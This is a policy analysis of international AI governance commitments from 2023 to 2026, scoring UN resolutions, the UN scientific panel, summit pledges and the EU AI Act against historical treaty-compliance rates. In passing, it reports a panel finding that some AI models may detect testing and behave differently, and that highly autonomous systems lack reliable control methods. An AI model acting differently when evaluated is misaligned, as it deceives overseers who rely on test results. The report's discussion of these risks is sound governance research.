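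In both 2024 resolutions, 78/265 (led by the United States) and 78/311 (led by China), the Assembly resolved to bridge the digital divides between and within countries. It did not specify how to measure those divides, and it set no target or deadline.

In each resolution, the UN General Assembly told the UN's own agencies to report on progress and challenges, but it did not ask governments for similar reports. UN headquarters would therefore be unable to tell a ministry that trained a thousand engineers because of the Chinese resolution from one that ignored it. The G20 analysts in Toronto tracked individual countries, but they gave credit for supporting the resolutions, which is different from acting on them.

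The human rights clause in 78/265, the only limit on conduct in the three resolutions, also covers AI systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights. The Assembly did not name any such system or appoint anyone to identify one. A government that tracks its critics with face recognition could argue that the software is lawful when officials use it properly.

The UN General Assembly's Chinese-led resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), requests one product that an outsider could check. It asks the Secretary-General to report, with recommendations, on the "unique challenges" developing countries face in building AI capacity, during the session from September 2025 to September 2026. The closest match appears to be the Secretary-General's 20-page report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*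 (2025). However, that report came out two months before the session began, responded to a different resolution, and covers financing rather than the full range of challenges. The requested report might instead be a few pages in another UN document, because the Assembly told the Secretary-General to work within "existing resources, processes and documents".

Some capacity-building has followed. In July 2026 António Guterres, the Secretary-General, said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The Assembly had encouraged such centres in resolution 78/311. Nominating a centre is easy, and the number of nominations doesn't show how many people the centres will train. Guterres had still not made his recommendations on a larger idea, a Global Fund for AI, almost two years after a UN advisory body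 proposed one.

### How the panel came about

The 2025 resolution carried out a promise from the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology from September 2024. In the compact, governments decided to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI but left the details for later. The table compares those details with what happened.

| What the Assembly decided in August 2025 | What happened |
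|---|---|
| Launch the Dialogue during the leaders' week in September 2025 | Launch on 25 September 2025 |
| Appoint 40 experts after an open call, with no more than two of any nationality | 40 experts from 37 countries, out of more than 2,600 candidates |
| Have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country | Yoshua Bengio of Canada and the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines |
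| Present an annual report at the Dialogue | Preliminary report on 1 July 2026 |
| Hold the first Dialogue in Geneva in 2026 | Meeting on 6 and 7 July 2026 |

IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance* gives the launch date. The United States voted against the list of experts in February 2026, but two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, joined the panel.

The panel first met on 3 March, gathered in Madrid in April and held more than 60 virtual meetings. Ressa told journalists that the panel had written the report in about a month and a half, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. By comparison, the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, takes six or seven years over each round of assessments. Governments got a report that was still fairly current, but the panel had little time to consult outside experts and plans to consult them more for later reports. The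 United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

### What the panel found about governance

The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers topics from farming to elections. Its main finding on governance is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. No outsider verifies the companies' risk thresholds. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so even an honest company can get a misleading result.

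The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, including binding laws, technical standards and voluntary commitments by developers. Most work at the level of individual companies, and few include a way to measure whether they make any difference. The panel warns that governance could become symbolic without such measurement, and this warning applies to both 2024 resolutions.

The panel's members acknowledge that evidence on how well instruments such as compulsory licences and voluntary tests work "remains thin", and they plan a separate brief on the question. A government choosing between the two would not learn from the preliminary report which works better.

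Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different backgrounds had to agree on them. That slightly overstates the agreement, since according to the report's disclaimer, the text represents a broad consensus and no member has to endorse every point.

### A panel that cannot recommend and a dialogue that cannot decide

At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and make it harder to provide scientific evidence. Ressa said that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", where governments would take part.

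The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice, not to prescribe anything. The only document it requires from each meeting is a summary by the two co-chairs, which governments do not have to approve. The Assembly did not expressly forbid a binding agreement, but it provided no procedure for reaching one. At the first Dialogue, in Geneva, governments could therefore hear the evidence and one another's views, but they had no decision to take.

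This division of labour is sensible, but the resolution does not oblige any government or UN body to say what it will do about the panel's findings. One of those findings is that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems.

The panel's mandate excludes military AI, and the panel interpreted this to also exclude chemical and biological misuse that concerns the military. It can therefore study whether a chatbot would help a terrorist make such a weapon, but not whether an army would use the same model to make one. The Assembly deals with military AI in other resolutions, such as the one on nuclear command.

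### Money and independence

The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation, did so. The secretariat writes in the preliminary report that the panel could not have done its work without them. The list of donors is public, as the Assembly wanted, but omits the amounts.

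Three governments and one foundation are few donors for a global institution. There is no sign that they influenced the findings, and the members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The greater danger is that a donor stops giving. The UN could not easily replace the money, because member states often pay their regular contributions late or not in full, as Guterres complained at the launch.

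Tony Oweke, a researcher who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes other pressures in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, although governments broadly agreed that the panel should be free of the industry's influence. The Assembly requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, so readers can allow for them, but disclosure does not remove the conflicts. Excluding everyone from industry would exclude much of the expertise on advanced models.

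Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN, whose agencies compete for responsibilities and donations. According to Oweke, they did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies. The preliminary report shows that the office coordinates the secretariat anyway and handles its fundraising and communications. Staff from other UN bodies serve as rapporteurs. The editors answer to the panel for the report's content. This protects the text reasonably well, but the office still has an interest in a larger UN role.

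In its report, the panel describes the AI summits and similar meetings as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. The members may well be right, but these two passages come close to a recommendation that favours the UN, which created the panel.

### Bengio's two reports

The panel's work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, mostly on what advanced AI can do and how it might go wrong. The UN report also covers much more, including jobs, languages and children's welfare. The two differ mainly in their government backing, since the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, while far fewer governments nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report.

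Some duplication is useful, because a country that had no part in the Bletchley process may trust a UN report more. But the two reports do not independently confirm each other, since they share a chair and the UN panel cites the 2026 edition of the safety report as evidence. If both describe the same risk, a reader would need to check whether the reports rely on the same studies before treating it as confirmed twice.

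### The American objection

The United States was once open to a UN role. Its draft of the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution acknowledged that the UN "uniquely contributes" to global consensus on safe AI. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us", according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). China co-sponsored the text.

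Under Trump, the United States turned against such a role. Its warning about "centralized control" concerned military AI but could also apply to civilian AI, because American companies build many of the leading models and a UN body in which every country has a say could try to slow or direct their work.

This is wrong as a description of the panel and the Dialogue, because neither can control anything, but it is more plausible as a prediction. Institutions often acquire new tasks, the panel has already suggested a larger role for the UN, and the second Dialogue will involve some negotiation. A government that wants to prevent UN regulation has a reason to object early, though it gave up some of its influence over what comes next by voting against the panel.

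### The case for the UN

Developing countries argue for the UN mainly because they have little say anywhere else. The preliminary report cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. According to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026), Guterres said a third of humanity is still offline and many developing countries receive only "a trickle" of private investment in AI.

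Countries that depend on foreign models also depend on safeguards developed abroad. The panel found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. One machine translation involving Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A small summit of countries with advanced AI industries could easily overlook such a failure.

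Oweke writes that in the negotiations on the panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some oversight of its administration and more influence over who joined. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The developing countries' position had a precedent in the IPCC, where governments also help choose the questions it addresses. Without such a role, governments have less of a stake in the AI panel's conclusions.

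The case for wider participation is strong, but joining the Dialogue does not give developing countries computers, engineers or access to a company's test results. They could get some of these from other donors without American help, but they are much less likely to influence the safeguards on American models while the US government rejects the forum.

### What is due in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, and the panel's next annual report will inform it. The co-chairs must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which is the closest the process comes to a negotiated result. These understandings would not be binding and could be as general as the summit declarations.

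They will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, where the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Governments could decide the panel's future after it has published only one comprehensive report and before its first members' terms end in early 2029.

### Scoring the promises

The table covers the main commitments in the three resolutions. It lists the promise to bridge digital divides once because its wording in the two 2024 texts is nearly identical.

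| Commitment | Class | What would break it | Lenient reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge digital divides (2024) | Procedure | Nothing, since there is no measure or deadline | Impossible to judge | Impossible to judge |
| Stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law (2024) | Behavioural constraint | Nothing, since nobody decides which systems qualify | Impossible to judge | Impossible to judge |
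| Report on developing countries' challenges (2024) | Report | No report by September 2026 | Partly kept | Not kept |
| Create a 40-member scientific panel (2025) | Institution | No panel | Kept | Kept |
| Provide UN staff to support the panel (2025) | Institution | No secretariat | Kept | Kept |
| Publish an annual report and present it at the Dialogue (2025) | Report | No report in time for the 2026 Dialogue | Kept | Partly kept |
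| Hold the first Dialogue in Geneva in 2026 (2025) | Procedure | No meeting | Kept | Kept |
| Hold the second Dialogue in New York in 2027 (2025) | Procedure | No meeting | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Consult governments on common understandings (2025) | Procedure | No consultations | Not yet due | Not yet due |

The lenient reader gives half a mark for the financing report, counting it as a substitute for the report the Assembly requested in 2024. The strict reader gives none, but that score is provisional because another UN document may contain the response to that request. The strict reader also takes half a mark off the panel's annual report because the panel called its first one preliminary.

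The lenient rate is (4 + ½) ÷ 5, or 90 per cent, and the strict rate is (3 + ½) ÷ 5, or 70 per cent. If the missing answer were found, the rates would rise to 100 and 90 per cent. Both calculations exclude two commitments that are not yet due and two that cannot be judged. If governments had broken the two that cannot be judged, the original rates would fall to 64 and 50 per cent.

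## Why were reports and institutions delivered but few limits on behaviour?

Governments delivered few limits on behaviour mainly because they promised few, and they worded most of those too loosely for anyone to show a breach. The table lists the scores from the seven preceding sections.

| Type | Commitments | Lenient: kept / partly / not | Lenient rate | Strict: kept / partly / not | Strict rate | Impossible to judge: lenient / strict | Not yet due |
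|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 7 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 83% | 1 / 3 / 2 | 42% | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Institutions | 9 | 7 / 0 / 0 | 100% | 6 / 1 / 0 | 93% | 1 / 1 | 1 |
| Procedures | 17 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 100% | 3 / 3 / 0 | 75% | 7 / 7 | 4 |
| Behavioural constraints | 6 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 100% | 0 / 0 / 0 | No rate | 3 / 4 | 2 |
| All | 39 | 18 / 2 / 0 | 95% | 10 / 7 / 2 | 71% | 12 / 13 | 7 |

The table leaves out the worked example about "intensifying" cooperation after Bletchley because its evidence stopped in February 2025. If governments had broken every commitment that was impossible to judge, the overall rates would fall to 59 per cent on the lenient reading and 42 per cent on the strict one.

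Institutions did best on both readings. Reports did much worse on the strict one. The only two outright failures on that reading were documents with a deadline: the Seoul proposals on risk thresholds and the UN report on developing countries' difficulties. A deadline makes failure easy to see, so the low rate for reports may partly reflect clearer promises.

Only six of the 39 commitments, or 15 per cent, were behavioural constraints. Two are in the Council of Europe convention, which does not yet bind anyone, and one is the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, which has no agreed text. The other three are the two Lima sentences on nuclear and military AI and the UN clause on systems that violate human rights. None of the six specifies a kind of AI model that companies may not build or release.

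The lenient rate of 100 per cent for constraints comes from a single case, so it is useless for forecasting. The counts also depend on how a scorer divides each text. A scorer who listed the convention's duties separately would count more constraints, though none would be due.

### Promising what they already intended

A high rate of compliance can mean that governments are reliable or that they choose easy promises. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She compares fifteen concerts there with fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

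The three political scientists were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations. They accepted the finding but thought little could be learned from it about harder agreements. They defined the depth of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. An agreement to cut pollution by 30 per cent is shallow if factories were going to cut it by 28 per cent anyway.

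In a simple model of trade, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them. Each benefits from the treaty but could gain more in the short run by cheating, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the agreed cut gets larger. Threatening two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat to retaliate for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the general result is that deeper agreements need stronger punishments.

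Arms control provides some support for this argument. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both countries had planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was more ambitious, and the parties cheated more. START is harder to explain because it cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that its depth is difficult to measure because the Soviet political system was collapsing at the time.

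If governments choose easy promises, they should keep most of their AI commitments, and any limits they accept should match what they were already doing. The nuclear statement from Lima fits this pattern, as does the EU's ratification of the Council of Europe convention, which relied on a law the EU already had. Britain also already wanted the scientific report and testing institute that other countries backed at Bletchley.

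The Seoul thresholds fit less well with the explanation that governments promised only what they already intended to do. If that were so, they should have managed to write a list of proposals. They may have thought the work would be easier than it was, or expected no one to hold them to an "ambition". The UN panel is another partial exception, because it would not exist without the General Assembly's decision, but it required almost no government to change its own conduct.

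Selection explains the high scores better than it explains the missing limits, because it leaves open why so few governments intended to limit AI.

### Competition and the fear of falling behind

In September 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said a global agreement to slow AI was unrealistic because someone would always be willing to speed up (EFE's *Vicepresidenta de la CE no ve realista un acuerdo global*). The same month, Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, said the United States would not let anyone regulate American companies so much that they could not outpace China (caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*).

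If competition is the main obstacle, governments would be likely to accept promises that leave their position in the AI race unchanged and avoid those that could slow them down. Most of the table fits this pattern. A report, a summit or a network of testers does very little to slow a leading country. The Lima sentence also left both countries free to develop AI as fast as they liked, and when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding, he insisted that it had nothing to do with competition.

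However, rivals often make agreements because neither wants to hold back alone. If the United States and China both delayed their most dangerous models by three months, the gap between them might stay about the same. Competition therefore rules out a shared limit only if each country also expects the other to cheat, or thinks it has more to lose than the other does.

It also does little to explain the absence of less demanding rules. Virkkunen considered common security standards, such as keeping the most advanced models away from terrorists, more realistic than a slowdown. Neither the United States nor China gains much when a terrorist gets help from a chatbot, yet no accord contains a specific rule about this. Such a rule could still affect some companies more than others, particularly those that let anyone download their models.

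### Could anyone check?

Governments may avoid limits because they cannot tell whether a rival is obeying them. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is running an approved model or a forbidden one. If this were the main reason, the limits that did appear would concern conduct outsiders can see, and the commitments that cannot be judged would mostly involve secrets.

The second prediction fails. On the strict reading, 13 commitments are impossible to judge, but only two of them because of secrecy or a lack of observable evidence. Those two are the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons and the promise to inform the UN's advisory body. The other 11 have no deadline, use an undefined term or let a government decide for itself whether to act. One of them promises to update a code "as necessary", which better monitoring would not make easier to judge.

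The first prediction fails too. The most clearly worded constraint covers nuclear decisions, which are among a country's most closely guarded secrets, while governments left some easily observed conduct unrestricted. For example, companies usually announce new models, so outsiders could notice if one broke a rule requiring independent tests before public release. Breaches of a rule on training or internal use would be much harder to notice.

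Diplomats may have chosen vague wording on military AI because they knew they could not check a precise promise, but they were just as vague about digital divides and shared standards, which are much easier to observe.

### Soft law when the facts are unclear

An international rule is harder when it legally binds its parties, defines precisely what they must do, and lets an outside body, such as a court, interpret it. A rule that lacks one or more of these features is usually called soft law. The Council of Europe convention is binding but imprecise. The 2025 UN resolution is precise about the panel but cannot bind governments to act on the panel's findings.

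When governments don't know enough to write a good rule, soft law lets them agree sooner, learn from experience and change course without renegotiating a treaty. It also lets governments with different interests support the same text. Breaking it brings a lighter penalty, which matters because punishment between states usually hurts both sides, as when a trade sanction raises prices in the country that imposes it.

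If scientific uncertainty explains the lack of limits, texts should be vague where the science is uncertain and become firmer as evidence accumulates. The vagueness of the Seoul thresholds fits this explanation, since the experts the OECD consulted did not think anyone could reliably estimate the risks. But the evidence on several risks grew between 2024 and 2026, while the summit texts became softer.

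Uncertainty is therefore only part of the reason. The wish to get as many signatures as possible probably explains the New Delhi declaration better.

### A new American president and a short record

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 changed the American position. The United States rejected the Paris statement, stopped backing the scientific report and voted against the experts for the UN panel. If this change were the main reason for the lack of limits, we would expect to see many limits before 2025 and few afterwards.

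The change of US president may explain part of the shortage of limits, because five of the six constraints date from 2024 and only the Shenzhen understanding came later. But those five were already weak when Joe Biden's government supported them, and his government also took part in Bletchley and Seoul, where governments agreed to none of the six. Every accord from 2023 and 2024 came out while Biden was president, so the change cannot explain what they lacked.

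Trump's return doesn't explain most of the lost marks either. Of the seven "partly kept" scores on the strict reading, only the one for continuing the scientific report results directly from an American withdrawal. When Trump took office, the Seoul ministers had already used about eight of their nearly nine months. His government has also reached agreements of its own, including the exchange on AI and the incident channel with China.

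The change may matter more for agreements not yet reached. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, the EU renewed its push for a global pact, hoping that a weakened Trump would be easier to persuade, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opportunity but would take time. Congress does not negotiate international agreements, so if talks make no progress before the next presidential election, that would not show that the president was irrelevant.

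Lack of time, the simplest explanation for the missing limits, seems to account for only some of them. The convention's two constraints are waiting for ratifications, but the other four constraints are not waiting for anything, and more time will not make "prudent" easier to define. If governments had only needed time, each summit would probably have come closer to a limit than the one before. More time may still produce limits, but legislators wrote binding rules in the same three years.

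### Limits in European law

The EU is the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of the table. It took part in most of the accords and has since begun to enforce limits of its own. Its AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms the models could cause. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how to do this, but the Act's requirements apply whether or not a company signs the code. Twenty-one organisations signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta did not sign (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

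The safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, covers four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. For each one, the company works through a sequence:

1. It defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.
2. It estimates the risk and adds a safety margin for mistakes in its tests.
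3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable and explains its reasons to the EU's AI Office.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it holds back, restricts or withdraws the model, improves the safeguards and assesses the risk again.

A signatory will "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it finds the risks acceptable. This closely resembles the companies' Seoul pledge and has the same weakness, because the company still decides what level of risk is acceptable and whether a model meets it. But the company must also send the AI Office its full safety framework and a report on each model before release, and give independent evaluators access after release. Officials there can therefore question a judgement that the Seoul pledge left to the company alone.

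Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order changes (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

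The AI Office sent its first formal questions in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their practices.

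Asking questions falls far short of blocking a model. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the questions with the full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. The EU has a much stronger system than any accord, but it has not yet shown that it will use that system against a leading developer.

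Part of the code may also be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares the safety measures in the third draft with the existing commitments and practices of over a dozen companies. Where a measure matches what a company already did, the law has not changed that company's behaviour. The law can still make the practice harder to abandon than a voluntary pledge, such as the pledge to pause that Anthropic abandoned.

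The EU has delayed some limits on other kinds of AI and added another. It postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. But since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, which is a plainer limit than any in the accords.

### Did the accords lead to these laws?

The accords did influence the wording of European law. Recital 110 of the AI Act, part of the law's explanatory introduction, refers to risks that "international approaches" had identified. One is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration. Another is the risk of models copying themselves or training other models, which the G7 code describes in almost the same words.

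That influence continued into the code of practice. Its drafters treated consistency with international approaches as a guiding principle from the start, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* (2024). The final chapter cites recital 110 when it lists its four risks. It also names the network of safety institutes, which came out of the Seoul summit, as a possible source of information about new risks. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international scientific report, led one of the groups that wrote the code.

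These links show that the accords helped shape the list of risks, but not that the EU regulated because of them. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before Bletchley, and lawmakers were already negotiating rules for general-purpose models when the summit took place. The EU also helped to agree the Bletchley and G7 texts, so some of the ideas may have come from the EU. Without the accords, the EU would probably still have passed an AI Act with similar duties and a somewhat different description of the dangers.

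The connection is weaker for American state laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act, which has similar aims. Safety frameworks were also the main product of the companies' Seoul pledge, but leading developers had written some before Seoul, and legislators could have copied those directly. California's law mostly requires disclosure, and developers do not need the state's permission to release a model.

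Illinois set a firmer limit in a narrower field when it banned AI therapy in August 2025. None of the 39 commitments concerns therapy, so there is no reason to attribute the law to an accord.

None of these laws changes the table, because the Bletchley promise of "risk-based policies" is too vague to score. Legislatures and regulators are therefore a better guide than summits for forecasting whether a developer will face a legal limit.

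The laws also help distinguish between the explanations. European legislators faced the same scientific uncertainty as the Seoul ministers but still wrote binding duties, partly by requiring companies to review their frameworks at least once a year. Competition did not stop California, home to several of the leading developers, from passing at least a disclosure law. Unlike a summit, a legislature can demand evidence and punish those who refuse to provide it. Downs and colleagues observed a similar pattern in trade and European integration, where governments strengthened enforcement as their agreements became deeper.

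On 1 December 2026 several EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. If the agreement copied the AI Act, it would require little change from the EU, which already has such rules, but a lot from the United States, where the federal government tests new models only with the companies' consent. Such a pact would need some way to deter cheating, which none of the accords from 2023 to 2026 provides.

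## What do historical base rates say about such promises?

Governments' compliance with their G7 and G20 summit promises has averaged between 70 and 80 per cent. Treaties outside trade and finance have mostly had no measurable effect on the problems they address, yet governments rarely leave them. These findings measure different things, and none gives the chance that a government will keep a promise to hold back a weapon or an AI model.

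### The summit averages

The Toronto groups have published several long-run averages of their summit scores. *G7 performance on macroeconomic policy* (Aslam) gives a G7 average of 78 per cent across all subjects. *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) gives a G20 average of 71 per cent, based on 447 assessments of promises made between 2008 and 2024. The G8 Research Group reported an average of +0.51, or about 75 per cent, for 1996 to 2011. A forecaster who wants one round number could reasonably use 75 per cent.

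Success here means action within about a year that meets the criteria in the analysts' rulebook, with half marks for partial compliance. The groups also score only a small share of leaders' promises, and nobody knows how the rest would have scored. The 447 G20 assessments are equivalent to 12 per cent of the 3,656 commitments, and the G8 average covers 313 of 2,875, or 11 per cent.

A long-run average can also hide a trend. G7 compliance with trade promises averaged 52 per cent from 1975 to 2003 and 78 per cent from 2004 to 2024, according to *G7 France: The Évian Summit*. The early figures rest on few scored commitments. *G7/8 Commitments and Compliance* (Bracht and Nguyen, 2018) lists 686 commitments from 1975 to 1991, of which analysts had scored 23. In six of the eleven years with a score, the average was below zero, meaning below 50 per cent. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen report that G7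 members scored between 90 and 96 per cent for the four summits from 2021 to 2024, then 80 per cent for 2025. A forecast based on the long-run 78 per cent would have been 12 to 18 percentage points too low for the first four summits and 2 points too low for 2025.

Counting only promises on subjects similar to AI makes little difference to the base rate. The G20's digital promises average 75 per cent over 19 assessments, and *G7 France: The Évian Summit* gives 74 per cent for the G7's, based on 22. The G7 figure may be slightly too low, because the yearly scores published beside it never fall below 72 per cent and exceed 90 in three years. Other G20 subjects vary more, from 81 per cent for macroeconomic policy to 48 per cent for regional security, although analysts have assessed only one regional security promise. The next lowest is crime and corruption, with 60 per cent over 16 assessments.

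Which government made the promise can matter much more. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gives an average compliance score of 70 per cent on 13 of the 174 commitments made at the November 2024 summit. Brazil and the EU scored 92 per cent, and the United States had the lowest score, 27 per cent. Biden's government had agreed to the Rio text, but Trump was president for most of the year in which analysts looked for results. The American score is therefore better evidence of how promises fare after a change of government than of American reliability in general. Biden and Xi made the Lima statement on nuclear weapons two days before the Rio summit opened, so it faced the same change of president.

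Summit promises, like most AI accords, are not legally binding, so these averages are a closer match for those accords than any study of treaties. Rapson, in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, suggests that G20 leaders may improve compliance by holding ministerial meetings on the same subject and using more strongly binding language. But Rapson belongs to the groups that produce the scores, so this is not an independent check on them. Leaders may also choose firm language when they have already decided to act, in which case the wording would predict compliance without causing it.

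### Do treaties change anything?

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, asked a harder question. They wanted to know whether treaties had changed the things they were about, such as pollution, child labour or trade. They searched some 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies, of which 82 gave enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to a co-author's interview in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

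Because the studies measured different outcomes, the researchers converted each result to a common scale that shows how far an estimate lies from zero, given its uncertainty, and then pooled the results in six subject areas. Only trade and finance treaties had a statistically significant effect in the intended direction. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. For example, the studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour.

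A government can score well on the Toronto scale without improving what a treaty is meant to improve. Suppose it signs a human rights treaty, passes the required laws and sets up a complaints office, but the police mistreat prisoners as often as before. A Toronto analyst would probably give it full marks for a promise to implement the treaty, while a study of how prisoners are treated would find no effect.

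Hoffman and colleagues estimated the average effects of treaties and did not count how many worked, so the word "mostly" in their title cannot be converted into a percentage, and "one subject area in six" is not a base rate of 17 per cent. A result that is not significant can mean either that a treaty did nothing or that the studies were too weak to detect its effect. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that many treaties may simply lack rigorous studies.

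The findings on treaty design are more useful for AI, although they are correlations. Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Smaller negotiating groups seemed to produce stronger effects, perhaps because larger groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it. These findings are discouraging for the AI accords, which rely on reports and meetings. The groups behind them can also be large, with 87 countries backing the New Delhi declaration. However, the review excluded treaties between two countries, so it provides little guidance on agreements between the United States and China.

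### How often do governments leave?

Laurence Helfer, a legal scholar, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or just under 5 withdrawals for every 100 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded in that period, or 3.5 per cent, had lost a member this way. Helfer still thought withdrawal was more common than other lawyers assumed, because a government had left some treaty about every ten days since 1975.

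The rate depends heavily on which exits are counted. Helfer's total includes routine ones, such as leaving an old labour convention because a newer version has replaced it. A later dataset contains 572 unilateral exits from 1945 to 2010, against 74,255 ratifications, or less than 1 per cent. Older treaties have also had more time to lose members. Of the treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, 14 per cent had lost at least one member by 2004, so a rate for all treaties would underestimate the risk of exit from a treaty that has to last sixty years.

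In these counts, success means only that a government has not formally left a treaty, even if it has ignored the treaty for decades. The rate is no use for most AI accords, because a declaration has no membership to give up. When the United States stopped backing the scientific report on AI safety, it did not have to notify anyone, and no database of withdrawals would include the decision.

### Which rate fits which question?

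The differences between these figures come mostly from what the researchers measured. The table matches each figure to an AI outcome.

| What the figure measures | Historical figure | Sample | Comparable AI outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a promise (G7) | 78% average score (Aslam) | A selection from 7,843 commitments, 1975–2025 | G7 members fund a promised AI programme |
| Carrying out a promise (G20) | 71% average score (Kirton) | 447 assessments, 2008–2024 | Members of a large summit act on a promise to cooperate |
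| Changing the world | Measurable effect in one of six subject areas (Hoffman and colleagues) | 82 studies of treaties between more than two countries | The Council of Europe convention reduces unfair decisions by AI systems |
| Staying in an agreement | About 5 withdrawals per 100 ratifications (Helfer) | Multilateral treaties, 1945–2004 | Parties to the convention remain in it |
| Holding back | None | – | A government limits a weapon or a model |

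Forecasting a single accord can require several of these rows. Someone forecasting the Council of Europe convention might ask whether it will enter into force, whether its parties will stay, and whether anyone will be better protected. The first question depends on the delays in earlier conventions, which are not in the table. The base rates are reassuring on the second question and discouraging on the third, and averaging them would not help answer either.

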